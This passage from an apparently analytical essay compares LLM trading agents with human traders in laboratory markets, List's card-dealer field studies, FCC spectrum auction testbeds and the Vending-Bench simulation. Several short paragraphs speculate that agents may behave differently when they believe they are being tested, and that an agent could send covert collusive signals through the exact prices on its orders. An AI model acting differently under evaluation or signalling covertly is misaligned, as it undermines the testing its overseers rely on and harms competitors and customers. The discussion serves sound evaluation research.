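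An older model thus completed nearly all its trades under one matching rule, while newer and more capable models often failed to complete theirs under another. Since both the model and the rule changed, the two studies can't show which caused the difference. Bargaining experiments suggest that the rule matters. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of models negotiated supply contracts, and the most capable models closed every deal and lost only 1.11 percentage points of efficiency. The average loss across all the models was 4.56 points, including 1.11 from failed negotiations. The failure of capable models to close deals therefore does not extend to every market.

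### Assets that make people overpay

People do well in double auctions for goods, while some models do badly. The reverse can happen in markets for shares, where people often produce bubbles. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an asset that pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 each round, with equal probability, while cash earns 5% interest. After 30 rounds, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. At a price of 14, the average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on the same money, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

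All traders submitted their orders at once, and the software chose the single price at which the most shares would change hands. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six models, using 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 markets of people. The mean squared difference between the price and the asset's value of 14 was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o, or typical errors of about 0.7 and 0.9 after taking square roots. For GPT-3.5, the worst of the models, it was 26.4, a typical error of about 5. For the average human price it was 429.8, a typical error of about 21, which is more than the asset was worth.

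Some of this accuracy may come from the instructions, which stated the buyback price and warned that late buyers who paid more than 14 could lose money. People received matching instructions in a video before trading and could forget the price in a rising market, whereas the models were given the full text every time they placed an order.

Henning and colleagues took their results as a reason not to use models as stand-ins for people. That conclusion has held up, but later results contradict the impression that models are sober investors. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran almost the same market for 20 rounds with 14 models. On average, prices rose above 14 and then fell back, much as they do with people. The mean squared error was 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 but 106 for GPT-4o Mini. It was 113.8 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 0.05 for Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same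 size. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged particular trading habits could also enlarge or shrink the bubbles.

### Forecasts that move the price

In another family of experiments, the participants only forecast prices, and a formula turns their forecasts into the actual price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated one such experiment from 2008 with 15 models. Six agents forecast the price of a share for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they come. The share pays an average dividend of 3, the interest rate is 5%, and the price is

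p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, the share's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an inflated forecast nearly comes true. The pull back toward 60 is weak, and agents who expect a rising price to keep rising can drive it up to the experiment's forecast cap of 1,000.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. Five of the six human groups had produced one. Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMo-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced one in every run, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of its runs. Seven models never produced a bubble but made systematically biased forecasts. The other three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60.

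Bubbles came from models of intermediate capability, which could fit a curve to recent prices and would follow it upward. The weakest models extrapolated too little to start a bubble, and the strongest mostly worked out the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 runs with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and in none of 40 runs with it switched off and everything else unchanged. A setting that many users never change therefore determined whether the market crashed. This makes the untested defaults in the double auction more worrying.

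Qwen3-14B matched the human groups better than the standard rational model did, but its bubbles took about 7 rounds to peak, compared with nearly 16 for people. They then took much longer than the human bubbles to lose half their height.

Some models may also have known the answer in advance. When Saxena and colleagues showed them the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could all identify the original study. None of them knew how high prices had risen in the bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash did not copy the human result, but it sometimes used the pricing formula, which the instructions never gave. Smith's 1962 market is at least as famous, but the models in that experiment did not reach $2.00, even if they recognized it.

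An earlier study shows that the harness can matter as much as the model. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two forecasting markets. High forecasts raised the price in the first market, as with shares, and lowered it in the second, as when farmers who expect a good price plant too much. People usually settle near the equilibrium within about ten rounds in the second kind of market but fluctuate for longer in the first.

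Both models reproduced this broad difference, though their strategies varied less than people's did. In the farming market, GPT-4 needed 10 to 15 rounds to converge and GPT-3.5 about 25. But GPT-4 converged only when it could see its own reasoning from at least the last three rounds. With only the last round's reasoning, it failed to converge in either market, even though it still had the full list of past prices. Saxena and colleagues later varied how much of their past reasoning three newer models could see and found little change, so sensitivity to memory also differs between models.

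### Mixed markets and new versions

Nearly all these markets contained only copies of one model, which is itself a simplification. Saxena and colleagues also mixed six different models in one market. Two of the models always produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, and the other four never did. Across 50 runs of the mixed market with identical settings, about half had a bubble, and some of the bubbles appeared after 25 calm rounds. Henning and colleagues also saw a bubble in one of their three mixed markets.

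The steadier models changed their strategy depending on which models they traded with. When Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast the fundamental value of 60, then switched to predicting what the others would do when those forecasts earned too little. It earned more than the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60 in the same position, but it followed the trend more cautiously and made the bubbles slower. Testing either model only among its own copies would have missed this change, because it stays at the fundamental value there.

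In Smith's terms, these experiments keep much of the environment and the institution but replace the behavior function. People's behavior was stable enough that results from one classroom predicted results in the next, but models' behavior can change with the version, the reasoning setting or the other traders present. Decades of evidence that the double auction works for people therefore can't establish that it works for models, and a good result for Llama 3.3 would have been a poor guide to Llama 3.1. An exchange that expects AI traders would need to test the versions its members use, in the members' own harnesses and in a realistic mixture, and repeat the test when those versions change.

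## Card dealers in the laboratory and on the trading floor

When language models replaced people in well-known laboratory markets, the results changed. The economist John List ran a complementary test that kept human traders and changed the setting. *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List 2005, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2006) studied dealers in collectible sports cards. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who made generous offers, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers with the same offers to dealers' tables at card shows, where the dealers did not know that anyone was studying them.

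### The laboratory task

Economists call the task a gift exchange game. A buyer names a price and asks for a certain quality. The seller takes the money and then chooses which quality to deliver. Better quality costs the seller more and is worth more to the buyer. List based the costs and values in his main version on a price guide and a survey of collectors, using the 10-point scale of PSA, a company that grades cards:

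| Grade of card | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to seller | $4 | $5 | $8 | $15 | $50 |
| Value to buyer | $6 | $8 | $15 | $30 | $80 |

A seller who cares only about money delivers a grade-6 card at any price. A buyer who expects this offers the minimum of $5, and each earns $1. Trading a grade-10 card would give them $30 to share. In earlier experiments, students playing the seller usually delivered better quality to buyers who offered more. Many economists took this as evidence of social preferences, a willingness to give up money to be fair or return a favor.

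List first checked whether dealers behaved like students. Each of 27 dealers made a single decision about an unnamed good, and every extra dollar offered brought the buyer about $1.10 in extra value. For another 32 dealers, whose instructions were about baseball cards, the figure was $0.65, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The last laboratory version used real cards. Thirty dealers brought their stock of one card, the 1990 Leaf Frank Thomas, to a room beside the show. Each dealer met two buyers face to face. One offered $20 for a card that would grade 9, and the other offered $65 for a 10. List paid the buyers a flat fee and told them not to haggle. Untrained buyers struggle to see the small flaws that decide a card's grade, but dealers judge them about as well as PSA does. List had PSA grade every card afterward, and the grades averaged 8.1 for the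 $20 offers and 9.1 for the $65 offers.

### The same offers at the dealers' own tables

On the show floor, buyers made these two offers to 50 dealers, spacing the visits to avoid suspicion. The 100 cards they bought averaged grade 7.1 at the lower offer and 8.2 at the higher one. The higher offer still bought about one more grade, but at either price the cards were a full grade worse than in the laboratory. That drop is roughly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Because value rises steeply near the top of the scale, the cards were also worth much less on the floor, about $8 instead of $20 at the lower offer and about $20 instead of $41 at the higher one.

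List then separated local dealers from visiting ones. He counted dealers as visiting if they came to shows in the area fewer than three times a year, did not plan to come more often, and had neither a shop nor an online card business. Visiting dealers had little reason to care what a local buyer thought of them. The two groups behaved alike in the laboratory, but only the local dealers rewarded higher offers on the trading floor.

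Local dealers might have been kinder, or they might have been protecting their reputations. List used sports tickets to tell these explanations apart. PSA had graded cards since 1987 but did not grade tickets until June 2003, so before then a buyer had no independent way to show that a ticket was worse than the dealer had claimed. List's buyers bought 150 tickets before and after the change, offering $10 or $30 each time.

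| Setting | Dealers | Purchases | Extra value to buyer per extra dollar offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, real cards | All | 60 | $0.45 |
| Floor, cards | Local | 70 | $0.31 |
| Floor, cards | Visiting | 30 | $0.01 |
| Floor, tickets before grading | Local | 36 | $0.02 |
| Floor, tickets before grading | Visiting | 24 | −$0.01 |
| Floor, tickets once PSA had announced grading | Local | 50 | $0.35 |
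| Floor, tickets once PSA had announced grading | Visiting | 40 | $0.02 to $0.03 |

None of the figures below $0.10 differs reliably from zero. While nobody could verify a ticket's quality, local dealers supplied no better tickets for $30 than for $10. They began supplying better tickets for higher offers after PSA announced in April 2003 that it would grade tickets, before it had published its criteria. Kindness would not explain this change, since it would not have depended on PSA's plans. List concluded that reputation explained most of the apparent generosity on the trading floor, and that reputation mattered only where buyers might return and could check what they had bought.

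Dealers' claims about quality followed the same pattern. In the laboratory, dealers promised a particular grade in 10 of 60 sales and kept every promise. On the trading floor, visiting dealers promised a grade in 26 of 30 card sales and delivered it in three. On average, they promised about a 9 and delivered a 7. Local dealers promised a grade less often, in 27 of 70 card sales, and kept 12 of those promises. But for tickets that nobody could grade, local dealers broke 18 of 22 promises, which was no better than the visitors' record.

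### A moral term in the utility function

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, offer a model that predicts such gaps. They write the utility that person i gets from an action a as

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v).

W is the effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes v. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on the stakes, the social norms n, and the degree of scrutiny s. Cheating someone out of more money is worse, and being watched raises the moral cost of a selfish act.

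Suppose a buyer pays $20 and asks for a card of grade 9. Under List's cost figures, a dealer who hands over a 7 instead saves $10. Suppose also that cheating feels as bad to the dealer as losing $12 when an experimenter will see the card's grade, but only as bad as losing $4 when nobody is watching. The dealer then delivers the 9 in the laboratory and the 7 on the trading floor. If a local dealer also expects to lose $8 in future sales when the buyer has the card graded, that loss and the $4 add up to $12, so the dealer delivers the 9 on the floor too. The lost sales belong to W, so a completely selfish dealer would also count them. If the item is a ticket that nobody can grade, the local dealer expects to lose no future sales and cheats as a visiting dealer would.

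The model predicts the direction of a gap better than its size, because nobody can observe M directly. Its prediction about stakes is less definite, because a larger sum makes cheating both more profitable and more wrong. Levitt and List expect the profit to weigh more in most cases. Where a choice has no moral side, such as choosing between a stock fund and a bond fund, M plays no part and the model predicts that people will maximize wealth.

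### Five differences between laboratory and field

Levitt and List name five influences on laboratory behavior besides the monetary payoffs: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, the selection of participants, and the size of the stakes. Moral considerations largely determine how much the others matter, so Levitt and List expect the worst distortions in games about fairness, trust and giving.

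Levitt and List's evidence on scrutiny comes partly from the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. In one experiment, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. A picture of eyes on the computer screen raised the share of people who gave anything from 55% to 88%. Levitt and List acknowledge that other researchers collected data that cast doubt on the first result. Snowberg and Yariv later found no evidence of observer effects in a set of laboratory experiments. Scrutiny may therefore matter a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

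Context includes the wording of the instructions, which the experimenter controls. Players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma at very different rates depending on whether they think it is called the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. But people also bring context with them. When researchers ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies, the Orma of Kenya recognized a game about contributing to a common fund as a *harambee*, their usual collection for a road or a school, and gave generously. People who deal with the same neighbors every day may likewise treat a one-time game as part of a long relationship, and the experimenter would then mistake their concern about reputation for kindness.

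Selection matters if volunteers differ from other people in the market. Some dealers who declined List's invitation to the laboratory later took part in the floor experiment without knowing it. They were less generous there than dealers who had accepted, though the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Snowberg and Yariv, however, found that laboratory participants differed from other people on only a few attributes. Laboratory samples can also understate trust and trustworthiness. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy than students in the same game.

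The evidence on the effect of stakes is mixed. Raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the total, but in another experiment, raising it from $10 to $40 made no perceptible difference.

Levitt and List also discuss two restrictions outside their list of five. The first is that laboratory games offer few choices, and adding one can change the result. People who can give away part of their $10 often do, but they give little if they can also take money from the other player. The second is that experiments are short. In a field test with real jobs, workers who received an unexpected raise worked harder for a few hours, then no harder than anyone else.

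People can also be more generous outside the laboratory than in it. Laboratory games usually involve strangers who cannot talk freely, and people treat friends and family better than they treat strangers.

### Replies from other experimenters

Colin Camerer, another experimental economist, replied in 2010. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a course paper about the debate, he reanalyzed List's card data and judged the gap between laboratory and field statistically unreliable. He also gathered studies that had measured the same behavior in both settings and found good agreement in more than 20 and poor agreement in two.

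List's own figures partly support the first criticism. The laboratory estimate of $0.45 per dollar has a standard error of about $0.21, so the true value could be close to zero or close to $0.90. The estimate for all dealers on the floor was $0.21, well within that range. The most direct comparison would be between visiting dealers in the two settings, but only nine of them took part in the laboratory market. This imprecision does not explain the drop of a full grade or the broken promises, which are much larger relative to their margins of error. Camerer's count of studies is harder to interpret, because researchers choose which behaviors to compare, and a behavior with a strong moral side may not resemble the average case.

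Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, report two more of Camerer's arguments. The first is that an experimenter worried about one of the five features can usually change the laboratory to resemble the setting of interest. The second is that an experiment meant to uncover general principles, rather than to guide a policy, need not match any particular setting. Kessler and Vesterlund reject the second argument because a general principle of behavior should hold wherever conditions are similar. They think both sides argued about the wrong thing, since most experiments are meant to find the direction of an effect and few experimenters expect its size to carry over.

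They make the distinction precise with a framework from Armin Falk and James Heckman. An outcome Y is a function of all its causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N). An experiment varies X₁ and holds the other causes at their laboratory levels. The size of the effect carries over only if f is separable in X₁, so that the effect of X₁ does not depend on the other causes, and Y is linear in X₁, so that every step in X₁ has the same effect. The direction carries over if raising X₁ always moves Y the same way, whatever the levels of the other causes.

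List's results fail the stricter test. Here Y is the value of the card, X₁ is the price offered, and the other causes include whether the buyer may return. The effect of price depended on who was selling: an extra dollar brought about 31 cents of value from local dealers and about one cent from visiting dealers. The results pass the weaker test only because the effect shrank almost to zero without reversing. A buyer who relied on the direction of the laboratory result and offered a visiting dealer $65 instead of $20 would have gained almost nothing from the extra $45.

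Kessler and Vesterlund know of no case in which the features that Levitt and List stress reversed the direction of a laboratory effect, but they do describe reversals with other causes. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. These auctions raised more money for charity than other methods in laboratory experiments, but less in field tests. The experimenters had assumed that everyone would bid, but real donors could stay away. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until someone accepts it. Sealed-bid auctions brought in more revenue than Dutch auctions in the laboratory, but less in the field. In a later experiment, researchers traced the difference to how quickly the price fell, which was around 1% or 2% a second in the laboratory and about 5% a day in the field.

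Kessler and Vesterlund attribute such cases to experimenters leaving something important out of the design, and do not count them against laboratory methods in general. This is a reasonable defense of experiments as a way of learning, since researchers found and fixed both omissions. But someone who had chosen an auction based on the first experiments would still have lost money.

Al-Ubaydli and List answered Camerer in 2013 in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*. They argued that nobody could draw strong empirical conclusions about whether laboratory results transfer until economists had run more field experiments connecting the laboratory to the settings of interest. This argument counts equally against Camerer's optimism and Levitt and List's pessimism. List still supports laboratory experiments. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026), he points out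 that without experiments, economists would have only the data the world happens to provide, which makes causes hard to identify.

### Competitive prices among real traders

Generosity largely disappeared when List left the laboratory, but real traders still reached roughly competitive prices. *Field Experiments in Markets* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2016) describes a study that List published in 2004. He recruited buyers and sellers from markets for sports collectibles and commemorative pins and kept them in their usual roles. They traded an item so damaged that it was worthless, and List assigned each buyer a value and each seller a cost, as Smith had done. Sellers stood at tables while buyers walked around and bargained with them one at a time.

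This was close to the private haggling in Chamberlin's classroom, where students had made too many trades. List's traders did much better. With matching supply and demand curves, theory predicted a price between $13 and $14, and the average price always fell in that range. Efficiency averaged 95% in the later rounds. Smith had made every bid and ask public, and List's result shows that experienced traders can trade efficiently without this. List and Michael Price later found similar efficiency with fewer sellers who each had several units to sell. In another study, German farmers and students who bargained in pairs achieved more than 80% of the possible gains in every version of the experiment, and the farmers did better than the students.

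The results on prices and kindness are not directly comparable, because the card dealers on the trading floor did not know they were in an experiment and the traders in the pricing study did. Al-Ubaydli and List explain that calculating efficiency requires knowing the traders' values, and that nobody has found a way to assign people values without telling them about the experiment. The pricing study therefore shows that the result holds for real, experienced traders who know they are being studied, but not how those traders would behave if they didn't know.

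Pricing will probably still be competitive when no one is observing the traders. Haggling over a price has little moral content, so under Levitt and List's model scrutiny should not affect it much. The market's rules also help keep prices competitive, as Gode and Sunder showed with traders that bid at random. But no rival offer or public price corrects a dealer's choice of which card to hand over. Whether a laboratory result holds elsewhere may therefore depend on how much of the outcome the institution determines and how much it leaves to the trader's conscience.

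### Which differences apply to AI agents

Levitt and List wrote about people, and neither they nor their critics applied their five features to AI agents. Doing so is an inference from Levitt and List's model.

Simulation awareness closely resembles scrutiny, since an agent that believes it is in a test may behave differently. But the comparison with card dealers is imperfect, because a dealer on the floor had no reason to think anyone was keeping records, whereas a company can log everything its deployed agent does. For an agent, the important difference is probably whether it believes real people will bear the consequences.

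A model's trained values are something like a moral term, but a prompt that stresses profit may weaken their influence only in the sandbox or only in deployment.

Context is the factor that applies most directly to AI agents, and it is easier to control with them than with people. A tester can copy the deployed agent's prompt and tools exactly, while an experimenter can't give a student a card dealer's memories. Some context still comes from the model's training, including knowledge of famous experiments.

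The analogy with stakes is only partial. An agent has no wealth of its own, so the only counterpart to W is the goal in its prompt. Its trained values could still make it respond to what others stand to lose, but its only information about those losses is text, which can be identical in a simulation and in a real sale.

Companies choose which AI models to deploy, so there is no analogue to people volunteering for an experiment or choosing a career in sales. If companies keep the agents that earn the most, those agents may be less scrupulous than the average model that researchers test. Similarly, Levitt and List suspect that some markets attract people who care less about fairness.

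Reputation, which explained the behavior of List's local dealers, may matter even more for agents. An agent that keeps no memory of its customers is like a visiting dealer, unless it is prompted to value repeat business. Many sandboxes could put any agent in that position because their simulated customers never come back or cannot check what they bought. Such a sandbox might make an agent look less honest than it would be in a shop with regular customers, the opposite of the error that List's laboratory produced.

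## Spectrum auctions tested in the laboratory before they were held

List took a laboratory task to an existing market, and the results changed. In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was about to auction radio licenses for the first time, so it could test the rules in a laboratory first and then build the real market to match.

A license lets a company transmit on certain frequencies in a certain area. The FCC had always given licenses away, at first after political hearings and from 1981 by lottery. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in July 1994.

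Similar auctions in other countries had already gone badly. *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth, 2002) describes an Australian auction in which a newcomer submitted the highest bid, the next highest and several more below those. It then withdrew its bids one at a time and bought two satellite-television licenses for far less than it had first offered. *Progress in Economics* (Alexandrova and Northcott) describes a New Zealand auction in which a student won a license for a small-town television station with a bid of $5. The winner had to pay only the second-highest bid, and the student paid nothing because nobody else had bid and there was no minimum price.

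### The simultaneous ascending auction

The hardest part of the FCC's problem was that some licenses are worth more together than apart. In Roth's example, a company values licenses A and B at $100 million each if it gets both, but values either one alone at only $50 million. Suppose it bids $80 million for each. If it wins both, it gains $40 million, but if it wins only one, it loses $30 million. Selling the licenses one after another would force the company to bid for A while guessing what B would cost.

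The FCC chose a simultaneous ascending auction. Preston McAfee had proposed this design, and so had Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson. Bidding on all the licenses opens at once and proceeds in rounds. After each round everyone sees the bids, and a new bid on a license must exceed the current high bid by at least a set percentage. Every license stays open until a round passes with no new bids, so a company that finds one group of licenses too expensive can still switch to another.

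Open bidding also reduces the winner's curse. When nobody knows what a license will earn, the company that overestimates it most is likely to win and pay too much. Seeing rivals' bids helps each company check its own estimate.

But if bids are public, every company would rather wait and watch the others. Milgrom and Wilson proposed an activity rule to prevent this. It measured a bidder's activity by the population of the areas where it held the high bid or made a new one. In the first phase of one early auction, a bidder's activity in any round capped its activity in all later rounds at three times that level, so a company active in areas with 10 million people could later be active in areas with at most 30 million. The multiple fell to one and a half in the second phase and to one in the third.

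### Testing the whole package

Smith's double auctions tested a theory about markets in general, using an imaginary good and rules he could simplify as he liked. A testbed experiment instead tries out the particular rules and software that a real market will use. Bergstrom compares this use of the laboratory to a wind tunnel. *The Results of Some Tests of Mechanism Designs for the Allocation* (Ledyard, Porter and Rangel, 1997) describes more than 130 auctions that researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) ran under controlled conditions while the FCC was considering its auction design.

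Theory alone could not settle the design. It predicted, for instance, that open bidding would reduce the winner's curse, which would raise revenue, and make collusion easier, which would lower it, but not which effect would be larger. No one had a model of the complete auction, with hundreds of licenses, limited budgets and bidders who make mistakes.

Charles Plott, an experimental economist at Caltech, found behavior that the theory had not led him to expect. In some trials, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until one remained. Bidders tended to stay in just to make a rival pay more, at the risk of winning something they did not want. The resulting price bubble was larger when bidders could see that rivals were still in. Removing this information from the screen might not hide it, because bidders in the same room could hear a rival press the key to leave.

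The effect of a rule also depended on the other rules and on details of the software. Plott therefore tested each combination as a whole and retested it after any significant change. Alexandrova and Northcott describe three stages. Students first took part in auctions on the FCC's own software, with values the experimenters had assigned. The experimenters then paid the same students to try to derail the auction, for example by withdrawing a bid and bidding again, and to keep diaries. Finally, the experimenters used a separate program to repeat all the calculations from the students' auctions, to find errors in the FCC's code.

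Through this work, Plott discovered a serious flaw in the bidding software shortly before the first auction and gave the FCC a manual backup system, according to Caltech. RCR Wireless' *High-school students test auction software* describes how the FCC paid 21 teenagers $15 an hour to try to break a later version. They failed but suggested about ten improvements, for which the FCC paid $50 each.

Plott also sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the first auction. His trials had shown that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee knew it could safely speed the auction up or slow it down.

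### Why the results carried over

Philosophers of science have used this case to explain when laboratory results transfer. In *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, Guala (2009) argues that market design offers the most favorable conditions for transfer, because the designer can shape the outside world to resemble the laboratory. Economists studying an existing market have to find out whether it resembles the experiment, whereas the FCC could make its auction resemble the experiment by using the rules and software that had worked in the laboratory.

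An earlier paper, *Experimental Localism and External Validity* (Guala, 2003), discusses a similar case from medicine. Louis Pasteur demonstrated his anthrax vaccine on a French farm in 1881, and the sociologist Bruno Latour argued that he succeeded by turning the farm into a laboratory. Latour concluded that experimental results never really apply to the outside world. Guala thinks this goes too far, because experimenters can name a specific target and check whether each remaining difference between it and the laboratory could produce an error. For the FCC the target was a single auction, and the main remaining differences were the bidders, what they thought the licenses were worth, and how much money was at stake.

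Plott judges a designed market by two tests, the first of which is whether it does what it was meant to do. The FCC wanted licenses to go to the companies that valued them most, and by this test the early auctions did well. Alexandrova and Northcott report that seven auctions from 1994 to 1996 sold several thousand licenses for about $20 billion, more than anyone in government or industry had expected. Similar licenses sold for similar prices, many companies got the licenses they wanted for neighboring areas, and few licenses changed owners in the next few years.

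None of these facts proves that the auctions were efficient, because nobody outside a company knew how much it would have paid. The researchers therefore compared the real auction with laboratory auctions that copied it as closely as possible, using guesses about how much each company would have paid. Prices followed similar paths in both, and since the laboratory outcomes were efficient, the researchers inferred that the real auction's outcome was too. Under the standard in Guala's 2003 paper, a match between laboratory and field is strong evidence only if the match would have been unlikely had the conclusion been false. The comparison would therefore be more convincing if inefficient auctions were known to produce different price paths.

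The evidence is much weaker on Plott's second test, which is whether the market works for the reasons the theory gives. In theory, open bidding reduces the winner's curse, but the designers did not trust it to do so alone, so they added activity rules and adjustable minimum bid increases. Plott remained agnostic about how the winner's curse operates when some licenses are worth more together. Alexandrova and Northcott conclude that the theoretical claims were incomplete, such as "open auctions defeat the winner's curse under conditions …", and that the trials identified one set of conditions in which the whole package worked.

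Anyone who wants to reuse the design elsewhere needs to pass the second test too, or they cannot tell which features are safe to change. Switzerland also used an ascending auction when it offered four licenses in 2000. It let companies agree to bid jointly, and the number of bidders fell from nine to four. The licenses sold for one-fifteenth of what the government had hoped.

### Coded bids and bankrupt winners

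The FCC's later auctions also had problems. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, examined an auction of 1,479 licenses that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so the last three digits added almost nothing to a bid. Some bidders used those digits to give a market's number and tell a rival to leave that market.

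In one case, two companies, USWest and McLeod, were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod already held the high bids in Waterloo and Marshalltown, Iowa:

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod: $287,000 | McLeod: $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod: $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest: $875,000 | USWest: $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod: $345,000 | |
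| 62 | McLeod: $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest: $1,059,000 | | USWest: $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod: $69,000 |

USWest had shown no interest in Waterloo since at least round 24. When it bid there, McLeod had to offer $58,000 more to get the license back. The final digits of USWest's bid indicated why it had made the bid. After USWest did the same in Marshalltown, McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester.

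Only six of the 153 bidders regularly sent coded bids or retaliated in this way, but they won about 40% of the spectrum. On the two blocks of licenses open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person in the area covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Cramton and Schwartz warn that their evidence is circumstantial. They found that prices were not noticeably lower in the markets where a bidder had warned off a rival. They suggest that these markets may have been unusually contested, and that the threat of retaliation may have lowered prices elsewhere. It is therefore uncertain how much money the FCC lost.

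The trials had not led the FCC to remove this channel, and it let bidders choose every digit of their bids until 1997, when it began accepting only preset increases. But laboratory research in general had given some warning. David Porter and Vernon Smith, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, write that experimenters had seen retaliatory bidding and other signaling many times. The 1996 auction kept most of the tested rules, but conditions favored collusion more than in the earlier auctions where those rules had worked. Competition was light, and companies had many small markets to divide among themselves.

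Another failure came after the bidding, in an auction of licenses known as the C block. The FCC let winners pay in generous installments, and all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. The total of winning bids from these years therefore overstates what the government could collect. The trials were poorly suited to revealing this danger because the experimenters told each student what a license was worth and ended the trial with the auction. Nobody could win a license and later find that its income did not cover the payments.

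Even licenses that a buyer had paid for could lose most of their value. Roth follows a paging license that sold for $80 million in 1994, resold for $20 million in 1999, and brought in about $3.6 million when its new owner was liquidated. He notes that no auction design can prevent the winner's curse when forecasts for a new technology differ as much as they did for paging. He adds that a sharp fall in price does not by itself prove that the curse caused it.

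### The influence of companies and theorists

Laboratory experiments were only one influence on the design. Many of the companies that planned to bid hired economists to argue for particular rules. McAfee represented Airtouch Communications, and Milgrom and Wilson represented Pacific Bell. Plott (2017) recalls in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* that "self-interest and fear" led companies to promote competing designs, since the rules could affect who won and how much they paid. He also writes that the experiments began only after the FCC had decided what to sell and when. By the time of the later trials, it had also decided to hold an open auction and to reject bids for packages of licenses. Some critics argue that commercial funding largely determined what the economists contributed, while McAfee and the FCC's adviser John McMillan credited the auctions' success mostly to game theory.

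This objection is largely right about where the design came from, but a trial can show whether a rule works regardless of who proposed it. Even if a company favored the activity rule for selfish reasons, students using the FCC's software would still have revealed whether it kept the bidding moving. Outside influence matters more to the choice of what to test. A successful trial does not show that the chosen design is better than an untested one, or that the FCC chose the right goals.

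Package bids would have let the company in Roth's example offer one price for A and B together, with no risk of winning only one. In a later laboratory comparison, the simultaneous auction became less efficient as the extra value of combining licenses grew. An auction with package bids was largely unaffected but took many more rounds. The FCC's tested design worked, but the package bidding it had rejected might have worked better in some conditions.

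Roth accepts that politics is part of market design and compares the economist's role to an engineer's. A simple model of a suspension bridge includes gravity and perfectly rigid beams, but the builder must also deal with wind, water, soil and metal. Engineers study these complications with physical models and computer simulations, and what they learn improves later bridges. Roth thinks economists should use experiments and computation alongside game theory, and publish the practical details of their designs. On this view, the coded bids were a fault that the FCC found in use and corrected, though some companies had already paid more because of it.

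### A testbed for one AI deployment

Like the FCC, a company deploying an AI agent controls many of the conditions in which the agent will work. If it wants an agent to order stock, it can test the agent with the ordering software, spending limit and approval rules it intends to use, and then deploy exactly that combination. The sandbox would provide much stronger evidence about this deployment than about the same model in another company's harness.

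The evidence would weaken if the company later raised the spending limit or gave the agent an email account. Plott's trials with different intervals between rounds suggest that the company could partly solve this by testing likely changes in advance to learn which ones are safe. A new version of the model would need a full retest, since the earlier market experiments found large differences between versions.

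The company cannot choose how its suppliers and competitors will behave, and a short test will miss losses that appear only months later. The company may also overlook some of the agent's abilities. The FCC did not give bidders a way to threaten one another, but they used the last three digits of a price to do it. An agent without a messaging tool could do the same if it can choose the exact price on an order or add a note for the supplier.

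## Vending-Bench and the shops that AI agents have really run

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has also moved from simulation to real businesses, though the two are less closely connected than the FCC's trials and auctions were. In February 2025, it published Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. It has since put agents in charge of real vending machines, a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Agents lost track of their own orders in both the simulation and the real businesses. But many of their other mistakes in the real businesses involved customers, employees and laws, which the simulation had reduced to a formula or left out.

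### How the simulation works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each of these jobs is easy, and the benchmark tests whether a model can keep doing them sensibly for months of simulated time.

The agent can search the web, send and read email, and check its bank balance and storage room. It gives written instructions to a second AI agent, which replaces the worker who would fill the machine, change the prices and empty the cash box. Each tool use moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, so it has a notepad and two databases for anything it needs to remember.

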